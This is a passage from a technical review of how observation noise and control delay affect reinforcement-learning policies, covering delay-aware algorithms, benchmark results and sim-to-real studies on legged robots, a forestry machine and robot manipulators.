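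The newly trained policy should also be tested in the clean simulator to measure how much performance it gives up to tolerate the noise and delay. The best gain for a one-step delay, about 0.58, gives 1.62 W when readings are fresh, against 1.00 W for the original policy. The policy with memory diverges without the delay it was built for. Success at one delay therefore shows that the task is solvable at that delay, but not whether a single policy can handle a range of delays.

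### State augmentation

Two runs can share the same sensor reading from five steps ago but be in different states now because they have since received opposite commands. If the policy treats the delayed reading as the state, the Markov property fails, because what happens next depends on more than that reading and the next action.

State augmentation repairs this by adding the commands issued since the reading was taken. For a delay of d steps, the augmented state is

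z(t) = (s(t−d), a(t−d), …, a(t−1)),

where s is a state and a a command. Given z(t), nothing earlier in the run improves the prediction of what follows. At the next step the policy receives a newer state, drops the oldest command from the list and appends the one it has just issued. Ordinary learning algorithms can then run on z as if it were a normal state, provided that the delay is known and constant.

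Including past commands in the policy's input makes that input larger. The two-legged walker in the DeepMind Control suite has 18 readings and 6 motor commands, so with a delay of 25 steps the policy receives 168 numbers, 150 of them from past commands. If there are only three possible commands, a delay of 10 steps turns each state into 59,049 augmented states, one for each possible sequence of past commands.

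Wu, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Strongly Delayed Feedback Through Auxiliary Short Delays*, show how much this growth can hurt performance. On Acrobot, a two-link pendulum that a single motor has to swing upwards, a standard deep Q-network with augmented states learned no useful policy once the delay passed 20 steps. Their own algorithm, given the same kind of input, still performed well at 50. An experimenter who had run only the standard network would have wrongly concluded that Acrobot becomes unsolvable at around 20 steps.

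### Why random disturbances make delay expensive

In a deterministic simulator, the delayed state and the commands issued since then determine the present state. An experimenter could start a copy of the simulator from the delayed state, replay those commands and give the resulting state to the original policy. The policy would then issue the same commands as it does without delay, except in the first d steps of an episode, before any reading has arrived. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* concludes that the best achievable return is the same with and without delay whenever the dynamics are deterministic, as they are in Gymnasium's standard MuJoCo tasks.

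If a policy trained under delay falls well short in a deterministic simulator, the cause is the algorithm, the network size or the training budget, because delay hardly changes the task there.

The guarantee no longer holds when the environment is random. In the paper's example, a player sees a fair coin and scores a point for naming the face that shows. Without delay, the player always scores. With a delay of one step, the player has to name the next coin before it lands, and scores half the time no matter how well it has learned the game.

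To study the effect on simulated bodies, the paper adds random error to every command before the simulator executes it. The error's standard deviation is a fixed share of the command's range, so for commands between −1 and 1, a noise level of 5 per cent means a standard deviation of 0.1. These errors correspond to the pushes w in the one-variable example. The learning algorithm is BPQL (belief projection-based Q-learning), a variant of SAC for constant delays. Its policy receives the augmented state, while its critic learns from the true states, as in the signal-delay experiments of the previous section. Each policy trained for a million steps at one noise level and one delay.

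| Task and noise on commands | 3 steps | 6 steps | 12 steps | 18 steps | 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, none | 8159 | 6027 | 5962 | 5730 | 3903 |
| HalfCheetah, 5 % | 7121 | 5400 | 5202 | 4989 | 4517 |
| HalfCheetah, 10 % | 6459 | 4377 | 3997 | 2611 | 3641 |
| HalfCheetah, 20 % | 4929 | 3192 | 1881 | 2042 | 1301 |
| Humanoid, none | 5266 | 5417 | 5283 | 5207 | 3639 |
| Humanoid, 2.5 % | 5292 | 5462 | 5393 | 1692 | 740 |

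The Humanoid results support the theory most clearly. With 2.5 per cent noise, the return holds steady up to a delay of 15 steps, where it is 5457, then drops to 1692 at 18 steps. Without noise, the return at 18 steps is 5207. Gymnasium's default control step for Humanoid is 15 milliseconds, so the drop comes at a delay of about a quarter of a second. A falling body amplifies unpredicted errors for as long as the delay lasts, which would explain why a small error can matter so much when the delay is this long.

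The HalfCheetah results are less tidy. Without noise, the return falls by 26 per cent between 3 and 6 steps of delay. Because the dynamics are deterministic, this fall must come from a shortfall in learning. Adding 5 per cent noise does not noticeably worsen the effect of delay, since the policies keep 70 per cent of their 3-step return at 18 steps with or without it. The effect worsens only from 7.5 per cent noise upwards, where the policies keep between 33 and 41 per cent at 18 steps. The paper nevertheless uses 5 per cent noise in its main benchmark to bring out the effect of delay.

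The table begins at a delay of 3 steps, so it cannot show how much of the drop from 8159 to 4929 in its first column comes from noise that would hurt even without delay. Each entry is the best of about a hundred evaluations made during training, which favours runs whose returns fluctuate. That may be why HalfCheetah with 10 per cent noise scores higher at 24 steps than at 18. The noise-free results at 3, 6 and 9 steps are close to those BPQL's developers had published, so a faulty implementation is unlikely to explain the early drop.

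### The Real-World RL suite

The Real-World RL suite, which Dulac-Arnold and colleagues built on the DeepMind Control suite, covers many faults besides delay and command noise. Its agents trained with these faults present, so its curves show what an algorithm can learn under a fault, not how a finished policy reacts to one.

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues trained agents with two algorithms. D4PG is an extended version of DDPG, and DMPO repeatedly reweights sampled commands by their estimated value and trains the policy towards the better ones. The tasks were swinging a pole upright on a cart and walking with a two-legged walker, a four-legged body and a humanoid. Each agent trained for 30,000 episodes with five random seeds, and the score is the average over the last 100 episodes.

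They first applied each fault alone, at increasing strength. Returns fell as the delay rose towards 20 steps, and late readings reduced them about as much as late commands, as the equivalence between the two would suggest. When channels containing only random numbers were added, the agents still reached their best performance on every task except the humanoid, though sometimes more slowly, so they had learned to ignore the useless channels, much as SAC did with its one noisy sensor. When each command had to last several steps, the four-legged body was affected least, although it has more sensors and motors than the cart or the walker. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues attribute this to its natural stability.

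In the suite, stuck sensors did less damage than dropped ones when the faults were mild, but in the camera tests on already trained robot-arm policies, frozen images were worse than black ones. The length of the fault probably explains much of the difference. A reading that sticks for a step or two is still nearly right, whereas a default value is wrong at once, but the cameras stayed frozen until the end of the episode. The suite's agents could also adapt to the fault during training.

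The suite then combines the faults at three levels. The "easy" level contains

- an action delay of 3 steps, an observation delay of 3 steps and a reward delay of 10 steps,
- Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on both readings and commands,
- a 1 per cent chance that a sensor sticks for one step, and the same chance that it drops out,
- ten extra channels of random numbers,
- a small variation in the body between episodes, such as a pole up to 10 per cent longer or shorter.

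Each of these alone left the agents close to their best return. Together they gave the following results.

| Task | D4PG, no faults | D4PG, easy level | DMPO, no faults | DMPO, easy level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 860 | 482 (56 %) | 859 | 464 (54 %) |
| Walker | 983 | 514 (52 %) | 978 | 474 (49 %) |
| Four-legged body | 999 | 788 (79 %) | 998 | 568 (57 %) |
| Humanoid | 934 | 103 (11 %) | 788 | 1 (0.2 %) |

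At the medium level, which doubles the delays and triples the noise, D4PG scores 75 on the walker and about 1 on the humanoid.

The humanoid's fall from 934 to 103 cannot be attributed to a three-step delay alone. Nine faults act at once, and the results do not show how much each contributes. The observation and action delays also add up, so 3 steps of each amount to 6, the value the suite assigns to a single delay at its medium level. The finding that 3 steps alone did little harm therefore doesn't cover the combined setting. At the DeepMind Control suite's default control step of 25 milliseconds for the walker and the humanoid, the total delay is 150 milliseconds.

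The easy level also changes the humanoid's body considerably. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues list a default joint damping of 0.1 for the humanoid, but this level draws the damping from between 0.6 and 0.8, while the walker's thigh grows by at most 11 per cent. This difference may explain some of the gap between the humanoid and the other bodies, although the order of the results, in which the four-legged body loses least, also fits the argument about stability.

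A simple extension would be to train with all nine faults, then with each one left out in turn, to show which faults cause the loss. Leaving out each fault would add nine conditions, or 180 more training runs per algorithm with four tasks and five seeds. The two delays should also be removed together because they act as a single delay. If removing both restored most of the return while removing any other fault did not, delay would be the main cause of the loss.

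Even then, a low return would not show that the combined task is unsolvable. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues describe their agents as naive learners that were not designed for these conditions, and present the results as a baseline for others to improve on. A policy that sees only the latest reading cannot work out the present state, however long it trains.

The suite does include one frozen-policy experiment, on the body's shape and mechanics. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues took D4PG policies trained under normal conditions and changed one physical property at a time, such as thigh length or ground friction. In many cases the policy failed completely. They then trained new agents while varying such properties between episodes, and found that wider variation slowed learning. Noise and delay need the same pair of experiments, with the frozen policy and the newly trained one tested on the same fault.

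### Algorithms built for delay

Wu and colleagues use nine MuJoCo tasks to compare algorithms designed for delayed readings. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and SAC trained without delay gets 1. They train every method for a million steps, with ten seeds and the same number of learning updates. The simulators are deterministic, so in theory delay should barely lower the scores.

The table shows five of the tasks at a delay of 25 steps. At Gymnasium's default settings, that is 0.2 seconds for Hopper and Walker2d, 0.375 seconds for Humanoid, and 1.25 seconds for Ant and HalfCheetah.

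| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Humanoid | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with state augmentation | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| BPQL | 0.57 | 0.87 | 1.21 | 0.12 | 0.59 |
| AD-SAC (Wu and colleagues) | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.72 |

SAC with state augmentation learns almost nothing on these five bodies, even though its input contains everything needed to reconstruct the present state. BPQL's policy receives the same input and reaches 0.87 on HalfCheetah. The difference comes mainly from the critic. SAC's critic also has to estimate future reward from the delayed state and 25 commands, while BPQL's critic uses the true state, a much smaller input. So the augmented state makes the task solvable in principle, and a critic that learns efficiently lets the policy solve it within a million steps.

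Scores above 1 show that undelayed SAC is an imperfect reference. BPQL at 25 steps of delay beats undelayed SAC on Hopper by 21 per cent, and AD-SAC scores 2.52 on Swimmer. Delay cannot have made these tasks easier, so the undelayed SAC policies must have been well short of the best possible return. Measuring recovery against a weak nominal policy therefore overestimates how much of the best possible return can still be achieved under delay.

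AD-SAC generalises the idea behind BPQL. It trains on the real delay and, alongside it, on an auxiliary task with a shorter delay, and it uses the critic from the auxiliary task to improve the policy for the real one. With an auxiliary delay of zero the critic sees true states, as in BPQL. The shortcut has a cost when the environment is random. The critic's estimates then assume that later commands will rest on fresher readings than the policy will actually receive, so they are too optimistic. Wu and colleagues derive a limit on the resulting error in the critic's values:

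error ≤ γ² L D / (1 − γ)².

γ is the discount factor, L is how steeply the critic's values change with the command, and D is the average distance between the best commands under the short and long delays. In a deterministic simulator the best commands coincide, so the error is zero. In a stochastic simulator with the usual γ of 0.99, L D is multiplied by 9801, so the bound is far too loose to predict a real loss.

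Their experiments suggest that the loss is small in practice. They added random errors to a tenth of the commands, set the delay to 50 steps and tried auxiliary delays from 0 to 5. The best auxiliary delay improved on a delay of zero by 16 per cent on Ant and by 5 per cent on HalfCheetah and Hopper. On Humanoid, Swimmer and Walker2d, zero was best. Picking the best of six settings after seeing the results inflates such gains, and the 5 per cent on HalfCheetah has a standard deviation of 28 points.

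At shorter delays, the results look much more like recovery. Wu and colleagues also tested a delay that was 5 steps 90% of the time and between 1 and 5 steps otherwise.

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Humanoid | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with state augmentation | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| BPQL | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| AD-SAC | 0.69 | 1.03 | 1.05 | 0.97 | 1.19 |

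AD-SAC matches or nearly matches undelayed SAC on four of the five bodies. On Humanoid, state-augmented SAC scores 0.15 and AD-SAC scores 0.97. If a frozen Humanoid policy collapsed at this delay, the fault would lie with the policy, because AD-SAC's score shows that the task is still solvable. Someone who looked only at the state-augmented SAC score might wrongly conclude that the delay had made the task unsolvable.

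### Delays that the policy cannot observe

State augmentation depends on a known delay, because the policy needs information about which of its commands have already taken effect. Over a wireless network, a command may arrive after one step or after ten, and the policy receives the actual delay only later.

A common remedy is to hold every command in a buffer until the longest possible delay has passed. The delay then becomes constant and known, so algorithms such as BPQL apply again. But every command is then delayed as long as the slowest one. In the one-variable example, if commands usually take one step and occasionally five, buffering them all to five raises the smallest possible variance from 2.44 W to 18.0 W.

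*Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* avoids the buffer with an algorithm called ACDA, which sends the packets of alternative commands described earlier. To choose a command for a delay of k steps, the policy needs to know which commands the body will execute before then. ACDA assumes that its previous packets also took k steps and looks up the commands they contained for that case. This guess is right only when delays change slowly. A learned model of the body then predicts the range of states in which the new command is likely to act.

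The experiments replay delays recorded over a university library's WiFi and add 5 per cent noise to the commands. Plain SAC ignores the delay. VDPO trains a delayed policy to imitate an undelayed one, and Dreamer learns a model of the body and trains its policy inside that model.

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Humanoid | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no memory | 168 | 3325 | 616 | 955 | 514 |
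| SAC with buffer and state augmentation | 681 | 232 | 388 | 595 | 482 |
| Dreamer | 1130 | 1222 | 1142 | 2867 | 1580 |
| BPQL with buffer | 2423 | 3209 | 2825 | 939 | 995 |
| VDPO with buffer | 2347 | 4159 | 1797 | 1008 | 2696 |
| ACDA | 4381 | 8369 | 3203 | 5606 | 4425 |

On HalfCheetah, adding a buffer and state augmentation cut SAC's return from 3325 to 232, so a remedy that is correct in theory did far worse than no remedy. On Humanoid, ACDA's return of 5606 shows that the task is solvable under WiFi delays, since it is about what BPQL gets with a constant 3-step delay and half the noise. None of the first five methods reaches 3000, so an experimenter who tried only those would probably conclude that the humanoid could not walk well under these delays.

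ACDA's margin over the other methods depends partly on buffer length. The main comparison used a buffer as long as the longest delay each network can produce, and other runs used shorter buffers that delays occasionally exceeded. With every buffer setting counted, ACDA was the best method in 15 of 25 combinations of body and delay pattern. For some bodies, a buffer sized for typical delays worked better than one sized for the worst case, though for others it made learning worse or erratic.

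## Comparing the simulated test with the real robot

A simulated stress test is useful only if it predicts how the real robot will behave. To check this, experimenters must run the same trained policies in the perturbed simulator and on the robot, then compare how the policies rank in each. Few studies do exactly that. Most train several policies under different simulated conditions, run each one on the robot, and infer from the results which conditions mattered. The robot tests described earlier, on Spot and on the quadruped with springs in its legs, did not separate the effects of noise or delay from those of other differences between simulator and robot. The studies below come closer to doing so.

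### A quadruped with a measured delay

In *Sim-to-Real*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) trained trotting and galloping policies for Minitaur, a four-legged robot with eight motors that drive the legs directly. An onboard computer runs the policy and sends target leg positions to a microcontroller, whose faster control loop turns them into motor voltage.

To measure latency, they sent a motor a voltage pulse that lasted one time step and moved it slightly, then timed how long the movement took to appear in the sensor readings. This time includes both action delay and observation delay. It was 3 milliseconds for the microcontroller's loop and typically 15 to 19 milliseconds for the policy's.

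Tan and colleagues put both values into the simulator, which interpolates between stored, timestamped readings, as Chen and colleagues do. A simulated step lasts about 6 milliseconds, so with a latency of 17 milliseconds the policy receives one sixth of the reading from two steps ago plus five sixths of the reading from three steps ago.

The simulated motors needed correcting too. The Bullet physics engine, which Tan and colleagues used, controls a motor's position by solving for the speed that satisfies the control law at the end of the time step. For a fixed target, with gains k_p on the angle error e and k_d on the speed, and a step of Δt seconds, this gives

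e(next) = e × k_d / (k_d + k_p Δt).

The fraction is between 0 and 1 for any positive gains, so the error shrinks smoothly however high they are, provided the motor has enough torque. A real motor controller can only use the angle and speed it has just measured. For a joint with moment of inertia J, the same kind of calculation shows that the loop is stable only if

k_p Δt² + 2 k_d Δt < 4J,

and any latency lowers this limit further. Gains that are safe in the simulator can therefore make the real motor oscillate. Delaying the policy's readings would not reveal the problem, because it lies in the motor loop.

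Tan and colleagues replaced the solver with a model of an electric motor. Their first version assumed that torque is proportional to current, and the real robot often sank to the floor when it ran controllers that had worked in simulation. Real motors saturate at high currents, so the team added a measured torque curve.

To find out what these changes contributed, they used trotting as a test case and trained 100 controllers under each of three conditions:

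- the plain simulator,
- the plain simulator with random pushes on the body,
- the simulator with the motor model, the latency and the pushes.

In each condition, the three controllers with the highest simulated return ran three times each on the robot. All of them had done well in simulation, but only those trained with both the motor model and the latency did about as well on the robot. The others did poorly. Training with pushes did not make up for the missing models.

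This design changes the motor model and the latency together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Tan and colleagues state that leaving out either one produces controllers that do not work on the robot, but do not report returns for those runs. Selecting the best three of 100 controllers in a flawed simulator is also likely to favor those that exploit its flaws most, which widens the gap between simulation and robot.

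In the same study, Tan and colleagues also tested frozen policies by changing ten simulator properties one at a time, with ten values for each. The properties included latency (0 to 40 milliseconds), the length of the control step (3 to 20 milliseconds), and the bias and noise of the tilt sensor. Policies trained with randomization had a lower average return over these 100 test conditions than policies trained without it, but their returns varied less.

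On the robot, randomization narrowed the gap between simulated and real returns. The best results came from randomized controllers that received only the body's roll and pitch and their rates of change. In all nine runs with these controllers, the robot trotted more than three metres and stayed upright for the whole episode of about six seconds. The spread of the returns was a better guide to performance on the robot than the average return under perturbation, which would have favoured the controllers trained without randomization.

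Controllers that also received the eight motor angles, for twelve readings in total, scored higher in simulation but lower on the robot. Tan and colleagues suggest that with twelve readings the robot is more likely to meet combinations that never occurred in training. Fewer readings also give delayed or inaccurate feedback fewer ways to reach the motors. The trotting policy needed little feedback because it only adjusted a fixed rhythmic signal by up to 0.25 radians. It still needed some, since the robot lost its balance at once when it followed the signal alone.

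### Separating latency from the rest of the actuator

A pure delay passes on every command late but unchanged. Many actuators also weaken rapidly changing commands and respond at a speed that depends on the size of the command. The four-legged robot ANYmal has such actuators, with a spring between each motor and its joint. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (2019), Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues trained a walking policy for ANYmal with each of three actuator models, keeping the rest of the procedure the same.

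| Actuator model used in training | What the model contains | Result on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Any commanded torque, at once | Fell before completing a step |
| Analytical | The actuator's own control code, measured dynamics, and hand-tuned latency, damping and friction | Fell before completing a step |
| Learned | A small neural network that predicts torque from the position errors and speeds now, 10 ms ago and 20 ms ago | Walked for five minutes without a failure |

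The robot's limbs shook violently with both the ideal and the analytical model. Hwangbo and colleagues say this was probably because the models did not account properly for the delays. That is plausible, but the ideal model omits both the delay and the actuator's limited speed, so we cannot tell from its failure which omission mattered.

The failure of the analytical model is more informative because the policy fell even though the model included several delays that the researchers had tuned against real data for more than a week. They explain that these actuators' mechanical response time changes with the size of the movement, so no single latency value fits. The same approach worked on Minitaur, whose direct-drive motors are much easier to describe with equations.

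A slow actuator weakens fast commands as well as delaying them. Suppose an actuator behaves as a first-order lag with a time constant of 10 milliseconds. Slow commands come through at full size and 10 milliseconds late, as they would with a pure delay. A command that oscillates 16 times a second comes through about 8 milliseconds late and at 71 per cent of its size, and one that oscillates 50 times a second comes through 4 milliseconds late and at 30 per cent. A wrapper that only delays commands therefore approximates this actuator reasonably well only when the policy's commands change slowly.

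The torque predictions support the same conclusion. On data from finished walking policies, the learned network was off by 0.97 newton metres on average and the ideal model by 5.74, on joints with a maximum torque of 40. The ideal model's error comes from the missing delay and from everything else the model leaves out. To separate these causes, an experimenter could freeze the policy trained with the ideal actuator and run it in simulation with a pure delay, with a lag but no delay, and with the learned network. If a pure delay of realistic length reproduced the shaking, latency would be enough to explain it. Hwangbo and colleagues did not report such a test.

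Hwangbo and colleagues ran one timing test on the hardware. A policy for getting up after a fall, trained to issue commands 20 times a second, performed the same when it ran 100 times a second. The motion is slow, with joint speeds mostly below 6 radians a second, and they note that walking often needs a much higher rate. They also found that two policies with similar simulated performance can behave very differently on the robot if their networks use different activation functions, the formulas that shape each unit's output. They explain that functions with no upper limit can produce extreme commands in states the policy never visited during training.

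### A policy that passed the simulated test

A simulated test can include noise and delay and still rank the policies wrongly. Wiberg, Wallin and colleagues (2023), in *Sim-to-real transfer of active suspension control using deep reinforcement learning*, trained policies to drive a six-wheeled forestry machine that weighs up to 31 tonnes. The researchers measured how long its hydraulic system took to respond to control signals, and found delays of 0.2 to 0.7 seconds for the throttle, 0.2 to 0.5 seconds for steering and 0.1 to 0.2 seconds for the suspension. The policy issued a command every 0.1 seconds in simulation, so the throttle was up to seven control steps late. At 0.8 metres a second, the speed limit set in the reward, the machine travels 56 centimetres in 0.7 seconds, and it has to stop within 30 centimetres of its target.

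Four policies went from the simulator to the machine. They differed in the reward, in the conditions during training and in the terrain.

| Policy | Penalty for changing commands | Noise, delays and a memory of eight observations | Final training terrain | Targets reached on the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | Not a planned difference | Only one usable run |
| B | Yes | No | Not a planned difference | 1 of 3 |
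| C1 | Yes | Yes | Uneven ground | 2 of 3 |
| C2 | Yes | Yes | Rougher ground with boulders | 3 of 3 |

Wiberg and colleagues tested each policy on a 25-metre drive over flat ground, straight ahead and with a turn to either side. They scored the simulated drives with perfect readings and immediate commands, then again with noise and delays added. Delay most hurt the policies trained without it, while noise made little difference to any of them. Policy A still had the highest simulated score with noise and delay added, but its score dropped sharply on the real machine.

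Policy A used bang-bang control for the throttle and steering. The vehicle still moved smoothly in simulation, but on the real machine the researchers could hear the hydraulic motors struggling rhythmically to build up and release pressure. The simulated test withheld each command for some steps and then let the actuator respond at once, so it modeled the delay but not the pressure dynamics caused by rapid switching. The reward used for scoring also did not penalize switching. Logging how much the commands changed from step to step would have exposed the problem in policy A, and in the jerky policy on the elastic quadruped.

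An error in the satellite positioning left only one usable real run for policy A, the drive straight ahead, so the drop in A's score is based on a single trial. Policies A and B both produced wiggly paths, while C1 and C2 drove smoothly towards the target. C1 transferred best as measured by reward, although C2 reached more targets.

Wiberg and colleagues conclude that, apart from the actuator model, training with delays had the largest effect on transfer. The comparison of B with C1 fits this but does not isolate the effect of delay, because C1 also trained with noise and received eight past observations. Wiberg and colleagues consider the effect of noise unclear because the simulated ground forces, the suspension's main feedback, were already noisy.

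### Added delay and the gait of legged robots

*LoComposition* (2026) tests delay alone, on two frozen quadruped policies labelled LP and LEP. LP handled harder terrain than LEP in simulation but transferred worse to the robot. To find out why, the researchers ran both policies over identical simulated terrain, with and without 20 milliseconds of added action delay. Neither had trained with this delay.

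| Policy | Speed error, no added delay | Speed error, 20 ms added | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEP | 0.19 | 0.26 | 37 per cent |
| LP | 0.17 | 0.47 | 176 per cent |

Without the delay, LP followed the commanded speed slightly better than LEP. With the delay, LP's error nearly tripled, and in one run on rough ground it tipped over after about five seconds while LEP kept trotting. Only the simulated test with delay therefore matched the hardware results.

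The gaits explain the difference. LP had no foot on the ground for 22 to 26 per cent of the time, while LEP always kept at least one foot down. A robot in the air cannot correct its motion until it lands, so a late command can cause a bad landing. LP hit the ground harder, with a peak vertical force about a third higher, and accelerated its joints 65 per cent more. Either could hurt transfer even without delay, since the simulator may model impacts and motors badly. The researchers also ran the delay test after they knew which policy transferred worse, and a test that ranked two policies at random would agree with the hardware half the time. Choosing the delays in advance and testing ten or more policies with different gaits would be a stronger check.

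A delay test reveals less about a policy whose gait sustains itself, because such a gait, like the open-loop oscillators, depends little on fresh sensor readings. Such a policy needs a push test as well. In *Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware*, Weddington, Ölveczky and Baccus (2026) measured a transport delay of more than 50 milliseconds on the Mini Pupper 2, a low-cost quadruped. They combined a model of the average actuator delay with a network that takes time into account, and report robust walking. The network also learned a self-sustaining rhythm that withstood 320 milliseconds of added latency.

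A robot can fall even when the simulator models its delays correctly, if other properties are wrong. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) trained a policy for Bolt, a two-legged robot, while varying the action delay between zero and two simulation steps. It identifies joint friction and actuator delay as the two indispensable factors for transfer, and reports that the robot collapsed as soon as it started if the simulator did not model friction accurately.

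### Noise and timing in robot manipulation

Manipulation studies are easier to score, because each trial ends in success or failure. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained policies for a seven-joint arm that pushes a puck to a random target on a table. During training they varied 95 simulator parameters, including masses, friction and damping. They added Gaussian noise to every reading, with a standard deviation of 5 per cent of that reading's spread. They also lengthened the 40-millisecond control step by a random amount that averaged between 1 and 8 milliseconds.

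Four kinds of policy were tested in the randomized simulator and on the arm. One had been trained without randomization, so its simulated score measures how a frozen policy performs under many simultaneous perturbations that were absent from its training.

| Policy | Success in the randomized simulator | Success on the arm | Trials on the arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No randomization, no memory | 51 per cent | 0 per cent | 10 |
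| Randomization, no memory | 83 per cent | 67 per cent | 12 |
| Randomization, last 8 states and commands | 87 per cent | 70 per cent | 20 |
| Randomization, recurrent network | 91 per cent | 89 per cent | 28 |

The four policies ranked in the same order in simulation and on the arm, which is the agreement a stress test needs. The simulator overestimated the worst policy, which succeeded half the time in simulation and never on the arm. The middle two are too close to tell apart with 12 and 20 trials.

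Peng and colleagues then retrained the recurrent policy with one source of variation removed at a time. On the real arm, success fell from 89 per cent to 29 per cent (17 trials) with a control step of fixed length, and to 25 per cent (12 trials) without observation noise. It fell less, to 64 per cent, when the mass of the arm's links was fixed, and to 48 per cent when the puck's friction was fixed. They infer that coping with the controller's latency and with sensor noise is important for transfer.

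The drops are far too large to be chance between trials, but the trial counts do not measure how much the results might change if the policy were trained again with a different random seed. The random extra time changes how long each command acts, but the policy still receives a fresh reading at the start of every step, so this test measures tolerance of irregular timing more than tolerance of old readings. The noise result does not prove that the arm's sensors were noisy, because noise in training also keeps a policy from relying on exact simulated values. That helps when the real arm moves differently from the simulated one, and the joint movements did differ significantly when the researchers sent the same target trajectory to both.

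*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) makes a similar comparison on a five-fingered robot hand. The policy turns a block to one target orientation after another, and the score is the number of targets it reaches before it drops the block, runs out of time or reaches 50. A control step lasts 80 milliseconds. The researchers tracked the block either with a motion-capture system, accurate to about 0.02 millimetres, or with cameras and a network that estimates its position.

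In training, they gave the block's position an error that stayed constant for the episode, with a standard deviation of 5 millimetres, and a fresh error of 1 millimetre at each step. They also delayed each motor's commands by one control step with a probability of one half, chosen anew for each episode. They grouped this delay with other effects that the simulator lacked:

- slack in the tendons that move the fingers,
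- noise on the commands,
- tracking markers that disappear or freeze,
- small random forces on the block.

Each condition below had one trained policy and ten trials on the hand. The last column is the percentage of wins for the fully randomized policy when each of its trials is compared with each trial of the other policy, counting ties as half a win. If there were no difference between the two policies, it would be 50 per cent.

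| Withheld from training | Tracking | Median, everything included | Median, item withheld | Trials won by the fully randomized policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation noise | Motion capture | 13 | 8.5 | 54 per cent |
| Observation noise | Cameras | 11.5 | 3.5 | 74 per cent |
| Delay and the other missing effects | Motion capture | 13 | 2 | 85 per cent |
| All randomization | Motion capture | 13 | 0 | 94 per cent |

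With motion capture, the drop in the median from 13 to 8.5 overstates the effect of leaving out the noise, because the two sets of trials overlap almost completely. The effect is clearer with cameras, but a gap as large as the one seen with cameras would still arise by chance about 8 per cent of the time if the noise made no difference.

Andrychowicz and colleagues attribute the contrast to the sensors. The motion-capture system has very little noise, while the camera-based estimates were off by 9.3 millimetres and 5 degrees on real images, so a policy trained without noise faced much larger errors with cameras. This suggests that both policies would have looked safe in a simulated noise sweep that stopped at the motion-capture system's error. A sweep up to 9 millimetres and 5 degrees would probably have shown the difference between them. The paper does not report such a sweep, so the prediction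 remains untested.

The puck study also tracked its object with motion capture, but its policy lost most of its success when trained without noise. One difference is that the arm's policy received joint positions and speeds, while the hand's policy received no joint readings. The researchers left out the hand's joint sensors because such sensors tend to be noisy and hard to calibrate.

Leaving delay and four other effects out of training reduced performance on the hand more than leaving out observation noise, but because all five were removed together, the result does not show that delay was responsible. Even the fully randomized policy did worse on the hand than in simulation, averaging 18.8 targets in a row compared with 43.4.

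*DiAReL* isolates delay better, but on a much easier task. Its policies control two joints of an industrial arm, which has to reach a point and stay there. They issue joint speed commands 50 times a second, and each training episode has a random delay of up to 0.3 seconds that stays constant throughout the episode. The study compares a plain policy, one with state augmentation, and one that receives estimates of recent disturbances. A separate network, trained in the unperturbed simulator, infers which command produced a given series of readings. The disturbance estimate is the difference between that command and the one the policy issued.

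With a delay and a constant disturbance on the commands, the policy with disturbance estimates held the arm closest to its target, both in simulation and on the real arm. The plain policy oscillated around the target. State augmentation did not help within the 10 million training steps, and it had not helped SAC in the simulated locomotion tasks either. In simulation, all the randomized policies scored below the policy trained without randomization, but the paper reports that this order did not hold on the real arm.

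With the delay but no disturbance, a simple proportional controller beat every trained policy on every measure. The formula from the first section shows why delay alone is a mild test here. The arm stays where it is when the commanded speed is zero, so the error does not grow by itself (a = 0), and a controller with gain k is stable for delays shorter than π/(2k). At a delay of 0.3 seconds, any gain below 5.2 per second is stable. A gain of 2 per second, which cuts the error to about a third in half a second, is stable for delays up to 0.79 seconds. Under the constant disturbance, the same controller stabilized the arm much worse than the policy with disturbance estimates, because it has no integral term to correct a lasting error.

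## Deciding why a policy collapsed

Most of the robot experiments changed several conditions at once, so they showed that a policy failed without showing why. In a simulator, the experimenter can instead change one condition and rerun the same frozen policy. Four explanations cover most collapses under noise or delay, and more than one can apply to the same policy.

The feedback gain may be too high. It was the best gain when readings were exact and immediate, as K = 1.2 was for the one-variable body, but it makes the body oscillate when readings arrive late.

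The policy may depend on a reading that the task doesn't need, as SAC did with the first reading in the comparison with oscillators. If that reading alone is bad, the policy fails.

A policy may get part of its return from a numerical error in the physics engine. That policy loses return when the engine becomes more accurate, even if its sensor readings stay perfect.

The delay may be too long for any controller. In that case no training method recovers the return, and cautious policies collapse as well.

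| Check | Gain too high | Unneeded reading | Numerical error | Delay too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the physics timestep, with no noise or delay | No change | No change | Return drops | No change |
| Perturb one channel at a time | Loss on channels the task needs | One dispensable channel causes most of the loss | No firm prediction | No firm prediction |
| Measure command change per unit of reading | Large | Large on that channel | No firm prediction | Can be small |
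| Inspect the frequency content of commands | Fast oscillation begins at a certain delay | Noise from that channel appears in the commands | No firm prediction | Slow swings or a plain fall |
| Run an open-loop controller | May beat the frozen policy under the fault | May beat it too | No firm prediction | Fails |
| Retrain under the fault | Return recovers | Return recovers | Uncertain | Return stays low |

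### Running the checks

The timestep check takes the least effort, but the control step has to stay the same length. In Gymnasium's Hopper, that means eight timesteps of 1 millisecond per command instead of four of 2 milliseconds. If only the timestep were halved, the policy would also issue commands twice as often.

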